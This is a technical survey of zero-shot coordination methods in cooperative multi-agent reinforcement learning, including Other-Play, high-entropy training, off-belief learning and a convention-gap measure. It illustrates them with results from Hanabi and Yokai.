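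Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-break. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a fixed random function that all designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. Agents chosen this way cooperated almost perfectly. Treutlein and colleagues proved that the method is optimal when designers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. They took this as evidence that the problem itself was badly defined, because a shared random function is also an arbitrary agreement, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one. They propose that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, but admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

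### High-entropy training

The strong reward for randomness that Forkel and colleagues used in training discourages arbitrary labels without needing a list of symmetries. It is a larger version of the entropy bonus that policy-gradient methods usually include, weighted by α. Once training has converged, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected future reward. This is the softmax rule described earlier, with η = 1/α, so a larger α makes the agent more random.

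Their simplest example shows why this can prevent a convention from forming. Two players choose one of three options at the same time. They get 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they get 1 point. Self-play finds one of the two 2-point solutions, but agents from many separate runs average 0 with each other, less than the 1 point they would get if everyone chose the third option.

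Suppose both players choose the first two options with probability p each, and then one starts to favour the first over the second by a small amount δ. The first option is then worth 4δ more than the second to the other player, who will favour it by about 4pδ/α under the softmax rule. If α is below 4p, this response is larger than the original preference, and the players push each other towards a convention; otherwise the preference dies out. At the threshold, p is about 0.27, so α is about 1.1, which fits the experimental range of 1.0 to 1.2.

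Above the threshold, the players still act quite randomly. At α = 1.2, they choose the third option 44% of the time and each of the other two 28% of the time, and they average about 0.7 points. But after training, the designer can make them always take their most probable action, the third option, and they then get 1 point with any partner trained the same way.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action after every history, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the theorem also covered ordinary training with finite steps and noisy gradients, but the authors found a mistake in that part of the proof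 and now present that case as a conjecture. The theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, but in Hanabi they behaved much as it predicts.

| Players | α = 0.01, self-play | α = 0.01, cross-play | Higher α, self-play | Higher α, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

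The higher α was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. Both settings use independent PPO with the same recurrent network. With four players, raising α lowered the self-play score by a quarter of a point, but agents from different runs went from failing almost completely together to cooperating almost perfectly. With five players, a different recurrent network nearly closed the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play, scoring 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play.

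High entropy fails when cooperation requires great precision. In another of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can send one of two free signals or spend points to show Bob the animal. Either player can instead quit for 1 point. The free signals have no natural meaning, so strangers should show the animal. If Alice must spend 3 points to do this, high-entropy training finds this solution at α = 8.1. If she must spend 8, a pair that always shows the animal and guesses correctly still gets 2 points, but high-entropy training teaches Alice to quit.

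Bob's randomness explains the difference. At α = 8.1, the softmax rule makes him guess correctly only about 71% of the time even when he can see the animal, so showing it to him is worth 6.7 points on average. After subtracting the cost, Alice expects 3.7 points in the first case and −1.3 in the second, compared with 1 point for quitting. During training, she never finds out that Bob will guess reliably afterward.

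Yokai, another cooperative card game, seems to have the same problem. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only by setting α so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

### Compatible with each other but not with human-like partners

In Hanabi, high-entropy agents from separate runs understand each other almost perfectly, but other partners may not understand them. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026), a paper mainly about programs written by language models, tested four standard and four high-entropy agents that Forkel and colleagues had trained. It paired them with human proxies (agents trained on records of human games) and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows the H-Group's conventions.

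| Partner in two-player Hanabi | Independent PPO | Independent PPO with high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 24.53 | 24.48 |
| Agent from another run | 15.63 | 24.43 |
| Human proxies | 13.60 | 11.64 |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 3.96 | 4.41 |

High entropy raised scores by almost 9 points with agents from other runs but did not raise them with human proxies. The high-entropy agents scored lower with the proxies than the standard agents did, but this may be due to chance, because the standard agents varied a lot and their average has a standard error of 1.54. The standard error for the high-entropy agents was only 0.09, so all four had evidently learned much the same way of playing, which worked badly with the proxies. The proxies average 23.80 among themselves, so they are not weak players, but they may respond poorly to moves that people rarely make.

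An agent can be fully legible to other agents of its kind and still confuse a human-like partner. The theorem guarantees that separate runs will agree and that their agreement won't depend on interchangeable labels, but not that an outsider would find the resulting conventions natural. A rule such as "a number hint means that the newest card is playable" respects every symmetry of Hanabi, but a person who uses number hints to protect cards will misread it. The training algorithm here does the same job as the shared random function that Treutlein and colleagues used to break ties. It leads everyone who uses it to the same choice, which nobody else has a reason to make.

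Chirra and colleagues therefore call high inter-seed cross-play "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for zero-shot coordination. Researchers still compare methods mainly by their cross-play scores.

### Does a different implementation make a difference?

Inter-seed cross-play, the usual test, runs a single program several times, but two designers who agree to use the same algorithm will write different programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play. They built 22 versions of it for Yokai, all based on independent PPO, and trained each eight times, producing 176 policies.

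The versions differed in details that published descriptions often leave unspecified. Wolski and colleagues varied the network type, the number of hidden layers and how the program sets its initial weights. They also varied how it adjusts the learning rate, limits the size of updates, divides its data into batches and discounts later rewards, and they used two entropy weights. They discarded 11 versions that scored below 5 points in self-play, since agents that can't play the game reveal little about coordination.

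Agents trained with the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents trained with different versions averaged 4.85. The confidence intervals allow a difference of at most about a third of a point. For Other-Play in Yokai, the usual test is therefore a good indication of how well agents from different programs would play together.

Still, the agents were not all compatible. In results from the Yokai benchmark that Chirra and colleagues reproduce, Other-Play scored 6.6 points in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play. Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tended to cluster around several values, as one would expect if the runs had settled on a few different conventions. An agent seems about as likely to meet an incompatible partner among runs of its own program as among runs of another.

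All 22 versions also came from one team, which chose the variations itself. Independent designers might misread the description or make larger changes. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, one learning method and one approach to zero-shot coordination, and they note that the result may not carry over to others. Forkel and colleagues' results in Hanabi suggest that it might not, since networks without memory needed a much higher entropy weight than recurrent ones before separate runs became compatible. Two designers who agreed on high-entropy training and the value of α could still produce agents that misunderstand each other if only one used a recurrent network.

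## Training agents to rely only on what an action literally reveals

Other-Play and high-entropy training discourage arbitrary conventions, but their agents still learn to interpret a partner's moves from how partners behave in training. Off-belief learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes this dependence. An OBL agent interprets every past action as if a fixed *base policy*, π₀, had chosen it, but plans ahead as if everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning.

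The usual base policy picks legal actions at random. If Ben treats Ann's hints as random, he learns from them only what the rules reveal. In the earlier example, he gives his green card a 22% chance of being playable and waits for another hint. Once Ann has also named its number, he knows it is the green 2 and plays it.

### The value of an action

Suppose it is Ben's turn and h is everything he has seen. As before, x is one complete way the hidden facts could be. Ben gets his belief about x from Bayes' rule, with the base policy in place of Ann's real one. Hu and colleagues define a *counterfactual value*:

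V₀₁(h) = Σₓ P(x | h, π₀) · V₁(h, x)

Here V₁(h, x) is the total reward the team can expect from now on if x is true and every player follows π₁. The value is counterfactual because it describes a team that followed π₀ until this moment and then switched to π₁. If Ben takes action a first and everybody follows π₁ afterwards, the same average gives a Q-value for that action, Q₀₁(a | h). The learned policy is a softmax over these Q-values:

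π₁(a | h) = exp(Q₀₁(a | h) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q₀₁(b | h) / T)

The temperature T sets how random the policy is. As T approaches zero, the agent almost always takes its best action.

### Why separate runs should agree

The policy π₁ appears on both sides of this definition, but the right-hand side uses only what players do later in the game. Nothing follows the last move, so its value depends only on the rules and the base policy. That value determines the policy for the last move, which determines the values of the moves just before it, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues use this argument to prove that each base policy leads to exactly one π₁ for any given T above zero. A positive T gives equally good actions equal probabilities, so ties don't make the policy ambiguous.

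The argument does not hold for self-play, where the value of Ben's last move depends on what Ann's earlier hints meant, which depends on the policy the two are still learning. A slight habit can therefore grow into a convention. Under OBL, if Ann began to favour red hints when Ben's second card was playable, Ben would still interpret them as random, so she would gain no reward from the habit.

Two designers who have never met can therefore each compute π₁ and get the same policy, so their agents will score as well together as either does with a copy of itself. The designers have to agree on π₀ and T, but not on labels or random seeds, and nobody has to list the game's symmetries, which Other-Play requires.

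The proof assumes a game of limited length in which players act one at a time. When players act at once, designers can put their moves in an artificial order and hide each move from the players who come later. The resulting policy may depend on that order, and it can also score poorly. In the game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, a random base policy makes the second player assume that the first is equally likely to have pulled any lever, so the 1-point levers look slightly better than the tenth. At a low temperature, separate runs of OBL agree on a policy, but it has both players choose at random among the nine 1-point levers. They average 0.11 points, no better than self-play agents from different runs.

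### What the other theorems guarantee

Hu and colleagues also compare the new policy's score with that of its base policy. If J(π) is the average score when everybody follows π, t_max is the largest possible number of moves and e is about 2.72, their theorem is

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max · T / e

So π₁ is at least as good as π₀, apart from a loss that disappears as T approaches zero. The loss arises because a softmax policy doesn't always take the best action.

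The published limit on this loss is too small. With T = 1 and three actions worth 1, 0 and 0, choosing by softmax gives an average value of 0.58. The loss on that move is 0.42, but the published limit is 1/e, or 0.37. A correct limit is T · ln N per move, where N is the number of available actions. This limit also goes to zero with T, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

A random Hanabi team scores almost nothing, so the guarantee means little for the first policy. It matters more when designers repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new base policy. If the policy eventually stops changing, it is close to an equilibrium, meaning no player could gain much by changing only their own play.

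The last theorem concerns base policies that ignore private information, such as one that chooses every action with a fixed probability. As T approaches zero, OBL then yields an *optimal grounded policy*, which makes the best use of grounded information, assuming everyone will keep doing so. The proof applies Bayes' rule once. If π₀ takes an action with the same probability whatever the hidden facts are, that probability cancels out, leaving only the grounded belief. As explained earlier, random legal hints in Hanabi don't quite meet this condition.

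### Useful hints from an agent that infers no intentions

An agent that sees no intentions behind its partner's moves still has a reason to hint carefully, because it treats only past moves as random. Ann expects Ben to make good use of every fact her hint reveals, so she gains by choosing the hint whose facts help him most.

Hu and colleagues tested this in the original version of the game where Bob guesses whether Alice sees a cat or a dog. The free signal is a light. The rewards are the same as before, except that Alice loses 5 points for removing the barrier that hides the animal from Bob, and Bob gets only 0.5 for quitting.

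The paper compares OBL with a *cognitive hierarchy*, a model from behavioural economics. Its level 1 player plays the best response to a random partner, its level 2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. The table shows what Alice can expect from each action under the two assumptions about Bob.

| Alice's action | Bob acts at random | Bob follows the OBL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 0.17 | 0.5 |
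| Remove the barrier | −4.83 | 5 |
| Quit | 1 | 1 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, Alice quits because her partner is a random Bob, who guesses wrong as often as right even when he can see the animal. An OBL Bob learns nothing from the light, but he guesses correctly once the barrier is gone, so Alice gives up points to remove it. In ten separate runs, OBL agents found this solution and scored 5 both with their own partners and with partners from other runs. Self-play agents developed codes for the light and scored 10 with their own partners, but with partners from other runs they scored 10 or −10 depending on whether the codes matched. The cognitive hierarchy's higher levels also learned arbitrary light codes and never found the grounded solution of removing the barrier.

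OBL should also solve the version from Forkel and colleagues in which removing the barrier carries an 8-point penalty and high-entropy training taught Alice to quit. With OBL at a low temperature, Alice can count on a correct guess, so removing the barrier is worth 2 points after the penalty, while quitting is worth 1.

### Learning from imagined hands

Computing a belief for every possible history is feasible only in tiny games. In a larger game, agents could follow π₀ up to some move, then switch to π₁ and train only on that move. This gives the right beliefs, but a random π₀ seldom reaches the positions that good players have to handle. Hu and colleagues instead train a separate network to supply the beliefs.

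1. Agents following the base policy play many games. The belief network learns to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen, one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest.
2. The agents then play with the policy they are learning. On Ben's turn, he picks an action and the game carries it out as usual.
3. The program also draws a possible hand for Ben from the belief network and sets up a copy of the game in which he holds it. It applies his action there, and Ann replies in the copy with her current policy.
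4. The rewards from these two imagined moves, plus the estimated value of Ben's best next action in the copy, become the training target for the action he took.

Hu and colleagues call the imagined moves *fictitious transitions*. Suppose Ann has been giving green hints only for playable cards. In ordinary Q-learning, Ben would play the green card, score a point and learn to trust such hints. Under OBL, the card is playable in only about 22% of the imagined hands, so he learns that playing it is too risky, even though it would have worked in the real game.

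Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning agents would still develop conventions even if they were given the grounded belief as an extra input.

### Bringing conventions back one level at a time

With a random base policy, the procedure produces a level 1 agent. Designers can then use this agent as the base policy for level 2, the level 2 agent as the base policy for level 3, and so on. Each agent interprets past moves as if the level below had made them, but expects everyone to play at the agent's own level from then on. In a cognitive hierarchy, by contrast, an agent also expects its partner's future moves to come from the level below.

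Conventions return, and an outsider can trace the reasons for them. A level 1 agent often needs two hints to get a card played, one for its colour and one for its number. It starts with the hint that makes the card more likely to be playable, given what its partner knows. In an invented example, the red, green and white stacks each need a 2 next, Ben can see no 2s, and the only green card he can see is the 1 on the table. Ann wants him to play his green 2. Ben would give the card a 60% chance of being playable if she named its number and 22% if she named its colour, so she names the number first. If Ben is a level 2 agent, he can use this pattern to infer that the card is probably not a 2 when Ann names green first.

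Hu and colleagues found that level 2 agents picked up patterns of this kind and that agents at later levels built on them. At level 1, agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. In another 28% of plays they knew only the number, often because the card was safe whatever its colour, like a 1 at the start of a game. Level 1 agents gave so many hints that they ran short of tokens, and late in the game they sometimes risked a spare life by playing an unknown card. Agents at higher levels played fewer fully known cards and relied more on what their partners' choices implied. Fukushima and colleagues measured the convention gap, which is the difference between the failure rate predicted from grounded information and the actual failure rate. It was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 and 21.7 for level 5.

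Every level is unique in theory, but in practice small errors build up. In the cat-and-dog game, higher-level agents from different runs began to disagree. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely occur in training. A level 1 Alice hardly ever uses the light, so how a level 2 Bob interprets it may depend on small accidental differences in how often she uses it for each animal.

### Scores by level

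In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues paired each agent with its training partner, with agents from other runs, and with three unfamiliar agents. The first unfamiliar agent mostly signals with numbers and comes from an Other-Play run, so the Other-Play agents had an advantage with it. The second signals with colours because it earned extra reward for colour hints early in training. The third is a human proxy trained to imitate 240,954 games from the website Board Game Arena. The table also includes *k-level reasoning*, a form of the cognitive hierarchy.

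| Method | Training partner | Other runs | Number signaller | Colour signaller | Human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| k-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
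| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

As the uniqueness theorem predicts, OBL agents do almost as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners. The difference grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4, which fits the idea that errors build up.

With the human proxy, level 4 scored nearly twice as much as Other-Play, and most of the improvement over level 1 came at level 2. The advantage over earlier methods is less clear at level 1. K-level reasoning did about as well as level 1 with the proxy, given how much its runs varied, and better than level 1 with the number signaller.

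The conventions that return at higher levels of OBL work better with some unfamiliar partners than with others. From level 2 to level 4, the score with the colour signaller rose by 3 points, while the score with the number signaller fell by 1.5. It may be possible to trace where OBL's conventions come from, but a partner whose conventions developed differently can still misread them.

In three-player games, level 4 averaged 23.02 with agents from other runs, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. With a human proxy, level 2 scored highest, at 14.09, but levels 3 and 4 were within the margin of error.

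### What it costs to do without conventions

The level 1 score of 20.92 out of 25 gives a rough estimate of how well a two-player team can do without conventions. In the same study, VDN agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 24.27. Doing without conventions therefore lowers the score by about 3.4 points, or 14%. With three players, the drop is 3.8 points.

A better-trained grounded agent might score higher, which would reduce the points lost by playing this way. But the random base policy gives the agent a little information beyond what actions literally reveal, so a perfectly literal agent might score slightly lower. Hints are also scarce in Hanabi, and grounded play may lower scores less in games where players can state more facts.

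OBL recovers most of the lost points when it allows conventions again, scoring 24.10 at level 4, only 0.17 below the self-play team. In two-player Hanabi, agents therefore lose far fewer points by giving up only the conventions that training settles on by accident than by giving up all conventions. Giving up the accidental ones clearly helps when agents play with strangers. SAD agents lost more than 21 points when they played with agents from other training runs, while the fully grounded agents lost almost nothing.

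### Newer partners and a newer implementation

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested the original level 4 agents with stronger human proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-Group's conventions. They also tested level 6 agents from a newer implementation by Forkel and colleagues.

| Partner | Original OBL, level 4 | Newer OBL, level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 24.12 | 24.35 |
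| Agent from another run | 23.76 | 24.32 |
| Human proxies | 19.70 | 14.92 |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 5.19 | 5.56 |

With the human proxies, the original OBL agents scored 8 points more than high-entropy agents, although the high-entropy agents did slightly better with one another. The OBL agents probably did better with the proxies because their conventions are built on facts and sensible play, which people also use, while nothing in high-entropy training favours such conventions.

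The newer agents understood one another better but did almost 5 points worse with the human proxies. They used IPPO instead of a form of Q-learning and went two levels further, so it isn't clear which change caused this. The theorem applies to an exact calculation with the same temperature and number of levels, so two real programs may still arrive at different conventions. Wolski and colleagues tested different implementations of Other-Play but left the same test of OBL to future work.

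OBL doesn't prepare an agent for conventions that people teach one another. The Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself but only about 5 with OBL agents. OBL builds its reasoning up from random play, and nothing in that process specifically leads an agent to conventions such as the H-Group's rule for Save Clues.

### Simulators, computing time and Yokai

Chirra and colleagues object that OBL needs a simulator for its imagined moves. A program can easily copy a Hanabi game and swap one hand for another, but in a task with real robots or people, nobody can return to an earlier moment and try the same action under different hidden facts.

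Training is also slow, because the levels must be trained in order. Forkel and colleagues report that a six-level OBL run for two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours on one graphics card. A high-entropy run took more than 40 hours, and its agents did slightly better with agents from other runs, averaging 24.45 to OBL's 24.30. If partners come only from the same training method, high-entropy training is the better choice for this game. The main reason to consider the longer OBL training is the original OBL agents' score with human proxies.

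OBL did much worse in Yokai, where players take turns peeking at hidden cards and moving them. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) point out that hints in Yokai can be ambiguous, while Hanabi's rules force every hint to be true. Players must also keep track of cards as they move and decide when the team knows enough to end the game.

In the version with nine cards and perfect memory, OBL averaged 4.0 points with its training partner at level 1 and 4.8 at level 5. With agents from other runs, it averaged between 2.1 and 2.8, with no steady improvement at higher levels. Other-Play averaged 6.6 with its training partner and 4.8 with agents from other runs. If the trained OBL agents had come close to the unique policy, they would have scored about as well with agents from other runs as with their own partners. Errors in the belief network, which has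 to track every card around the table, could explain the gap, but the published scores don't isolate the cause.

Even where OBL works, its agents follow a fixed policy and don't reach new agreements with their partner during a game, as Hu and colleagues note people do all the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) argues that existing methods mainly suppress arbitrary conventions. It instead gives agents a new signal from the game in progress, namely what they are both paying attention to.

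### Actions that explain themselves

People can also work out what an action means from the fact that it would otherwise be a mistake. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) opens with a real emergency call in which the caller ordered a pizza. The dispatcher first thought it was a wrong number, then realised that the caller was in danger and couldn't speak freely.

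In a small game used to study the idea, Alice stands on a balcony and Bob stands next to a lever. The lever brings out a trampoline with probability 10% and otherwise releases a tiger. Alice can see which it will be, but Bob can't. If neither acts, they are safe and score 0, and neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour. But if Alice jumps, Bob can reason that she would do so only if the lever brings out a trampoline, and he pulls it. A level 1 OBL agent in Bob's place would treat the jump as random and still think a tiger nine times as likely as a trampoline.

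The formal definition starts from a *blueprint*, a policy that all the players know and normally follow. A pair of actions, Alice's and then Bob's, is a self-explaining deviation if it meets these conditions:

- given what Alice knows, the pair leads to a higher expected reward than the blueprint;
- Alice's action would be very unlikely under the blueprint;
- Bob's response depends only on public information and on what Alice did.

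The last condition lets Alice predict Bob's response. A search method called IMPROVISED pairs each action the blueprint would never take with every possible response. It estimates how well each pair would do across all the private information Alice might have, assuming she follows the blueprint whenever deviating wouldn't help. Both players can do this calculation separately. Bob then chooses a good response, and Alice deviates only if she expects that response to help in the situation she actually sees.

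IMPROVISED solved the trampoline game every time. Among standard training methods, MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, found the solution in 2 of 20 runs, QMIX found it in none of 24, and VDN and SAD also failed.

The finesse in Hanabi is also a self-explaining deviation, since Ann's hint to Cem would be a mistake unless Ben held the missing card. Hu and colleagues tested IMPROVISED in 1,000 three-player positions where a finesse would work, using an agent trained to imitate people as the blueprint. One version played the finesse 264 times and another 269 times. SPARTA, a search method that changes only one player's move at a time, played it 52 times. In complete games, IMPROVISED raised the average score from 17.80 to 23.54. It played only 29 finesses in 100 games, so most of the gain came from other deviations.

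IMPROVISED doesn't require players to agree beforehand on what a particular move means, but it does assume that every player knows the others' exact policies and runs the same search. It also has to simulate many possible continuations during play. OBL could in principle provide the shared blueprint, since strangers can each compute it. But when Hu and colleagues forced the first two players to make their finesse moves, a level 5 OBL agent in the third seat played the right card only 32% of the time, compared with 86% for the agent that imitated people.

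A written guide can provide some of this common ground. Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by language models also played the finesse when the models had read a description of the H-Group's basic conventions.

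## Measuring how much meaning actions carry beyond the rules

When SAD agents played with partners from other runs, their scores collapsed. The drop shows that the original pairs relied on conventions, but not which ones. Either one code for nearly everything or dozens of small codes could have caused it. Fukushima and Puphal add that a score drop doesn't show when in the game the agents used a convention, how much it helped, or whether people share it. If agents from every training run learn the same conventions, as the high-entropy agents apparently did, their scores hardly drop when they switch partners.

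### Earlier measures

The simplest method is to read through games. Foerster and colleagues noticed BAD's use of red and yellow this way, but found much of its other play hard to follow. They also estimated that conventions supplied about 40% of the information. To do this, they compared a player's true cards with two beliefs, one based on hints and card counting and one that also used the partner's policy, and measured how much closer the second was. This method requires the partner's exact policy, which nobody has for a human player.

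Other measures record how much players know about the cards they play. *Information per Play*, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), is 1 for an agent that always knows the colour and number of the card it plays, and 0 for one that never knows either. A low value could mean that the agent follows a good convention or that it plays recklessly.

Another difficulty is that an action can carry information that nobody uses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. In its experiments, pairs of agents learned to play small games whose payoffs changed every round. Before acting, the agents could exchange messages that did not directly affect the payoffs.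 The messages predicted the sender's next action (mutual information was about 0.20 in the smallest games), so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before delivery. The original messages still predicted the sender's actions just as well, although no receiver saw them. In games without this replacement, changing a message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The correlation between messages and actions arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose both. With separate networks, it fell to 0.03. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) uses related measures to test cooperative benchmarks for the flow of private information and the influence of one agent on another.

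In Hanabi, a hint should change what the partner does even if the players have no conventions, because the rules ensure that every hint reveals something about the partner's cards. A measure of conventions therefore has to subtract the effect of that information.

### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues proposed such a measure in September 2026. For every card that somebody plays, they calculate how likely it was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. They then compare these predictions with what happened. Over N plays,

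Convention gap = (1/N) · Σᵢ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ

Here p̂ᵢ is the *literal failure probability* of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. The gap is the predicted failure rate minus the observed failure rate, in percentage points.

In the worked example, hints have narrowed one of a player's cards to a red or blue 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile.

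| Possible card | Copies the player cannot see | Would the play succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 of each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies would succeed, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in positions like this failed only 12.5% of the time, the gap for those plays would be 50 percentage points.

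The example assumes that no hint restricts the player's other cards. Usually some do, and then the calculation has to cover the whole hand. Let x be a complete hand that fits all the hints, and W(x) the number of ways to draw it from the unseen cards. The literal failure probability of playing card k is

p̂ = Σₓ W(x) · 1[card k is unplayable in x] / Σₓ W(x)

This is the grounded belief defined earlier, calculated exactly for one card. A simpler version that treats each card separately would overstate the gap between human players by two points.

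The calculation can be exact because Hanabi has a small, known deck and every play clearly succeeds or fails. Fukushima and colleagues expect the method to work in other tasks where one can observe success, but with an approximate prediction. So far, all the evidence comes from two-player Hanabi.

### What a positive, zero or negative gap means

Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games, the gap approaches zero if three conditions hold:

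1. The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the response they produce, meaning which cards a hint touches or which card a play or discard turns up.
3. The player acts only on the record of the game so far, including the partner's visible cards.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Under the second condition, the partner's past actions are equally probable for every deck that fits the record, and under the third, the player's own actions are too. These probabilities cancel, so every deck that fits the record remains equally likely, as the literal calculation assumes. The predictions are then right on average, however the player chooses which cards to play. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

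The result also holds for any group of plays that a researcher selects using only the record up to each play and the card played, but not if the researcher selects games by how they ended. For example, leaving out lost games removes failed plays, which widens the gap.

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, such as a chat message or a deck they have seen before, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices revealed something beyond their literal content.

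A *positive* gap means that plays failed less often than predicted. A fixed habit can produce a large gap without any agreed code or good play. Fukushima and colleagues paired a program that hints at playable cards with one that always plays the newest card its partner has just hinted. The second program's plays had a literal failure probability of 47% but failed 31% of the time, a gap of 15.5 points.

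A gap of zero may mean that the partner's choices revealed nothing more, or that the player plays only cards that are certain to succeed, which makes both the predicted and the observed failure rates zero. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. For example, when a level 1 OBL agent played with a level 5 partner, its overall gap was +0.1, but the gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had touched, +2.5 on cards touched once, and +0.3 on cards touched more often.

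A *negative* gap means that plays failed more often than predicted. An informative partner can cause this too. If Ann tends to point at playable cards, the cards she leaves alone are less likely to be playable than the literal calculation suggests, so Ben will fail more often than predicted if he ignores this and plays one of them. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, a gap in either direction is evidence of positive signalling but doesn't establish positive listening.

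The size of the gap doesn't measure how much information passed between the players, either. The gap can't exceed the predicted failure rate, which is low for careful players, so their gap can only be small.

### People, rule-based agents and off-belief learning

The table shows the main results. The human games come from the public website hanab.live. Seven simple rule-based programs played one another in every combination, and the OBL agents played with copies of themselves.

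| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Rule-based agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| OBL, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| OBL, level 2 | 24,204 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| OBL, level 3 | 24,538 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24,731 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| OBL, level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

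People made plays that looked risky, and these usually succeeded. Most of the human gap came from cards that a single hint had touched, which made up 65% of plays. These had a predicted failure rate of 41% but failed 5.5% of the time. Fukushima and colleagues also found that the card that looked safest on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card people chose. This suggests that people were using their partners' signals, which cannot be concluded from the gap alone.

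However, these players probably rely on conventions more than casual players do, because the website's community publishes and teaches the H-Group's conventions. Even pairs who were almost strangers, with one game together and no more than two games each in the data, had a gap of 22.1 points, so they seem to have arrived already knowing the same system.

The rule-based agents' result is weak evidence about their hints. Four of the seven programs played only cards that were certain to succeed, so their gap was zero whatever their partners did. Two others took moderate risks and also had gaps near zero. The last, which plays a card if it has at least a 25% chance of success, failed more often than predicted. Several of these programs hint at playable cards, and one was the hinting partner in the pair that reached 15.5 points. Its choices carried useful information, but the other programs mostly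 waited to play a card until it was certain to succeed.

Among the OBL agents, the gap grows with each level. Higher levels play riskier-looking cards than level 1 but fail less often. No theorem requires this order, and the table uses only one trained model per level, but Fukushima and Puphal found the same order from level 2 to level 5 in all five sets of models they checked. Level 1's small positive gap is unsurprising because its partner is trained to choose useful hints, and these choices give a little information about which cards are playable.

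A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 averaged 24.2 points per game, while the human pairs averaged 18.5 with a larger gap.

### Where the gap lies

Because the gap is an average over plays, researchers can break it down by situation. Fukushima and Puphal did this in October 2026 for the same human games and OBL agents. Each entry below gives the share of plays in that situation, with the convention gap in brackets. The last two rows overlap with those above.

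| Situation when the card was played | OBL, level 1 | OBL, level 5 | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour hint had just touched it | 18.1% (+1.0) | 40.4% (+40.3) | 29.0% (+40.9) |
| A number hint had just touched it | 36.9% (+3.7) | 24.3% (+11.9) | 24.5% (+20.1) |
| A hint had touched it earlier | 40.6% (+1.3) | 33.7% (+6.4) | 41.1% (+16.8) |
| No hint had touched it, newest card | 2.0% (−13.9) | 0.8% (+23.5) | 2.9% (+48.8) |
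| No hint had touched it, older card | 2.3% (−9.8) | 0.7% (+18.3) | 2.5% (+43.2) |
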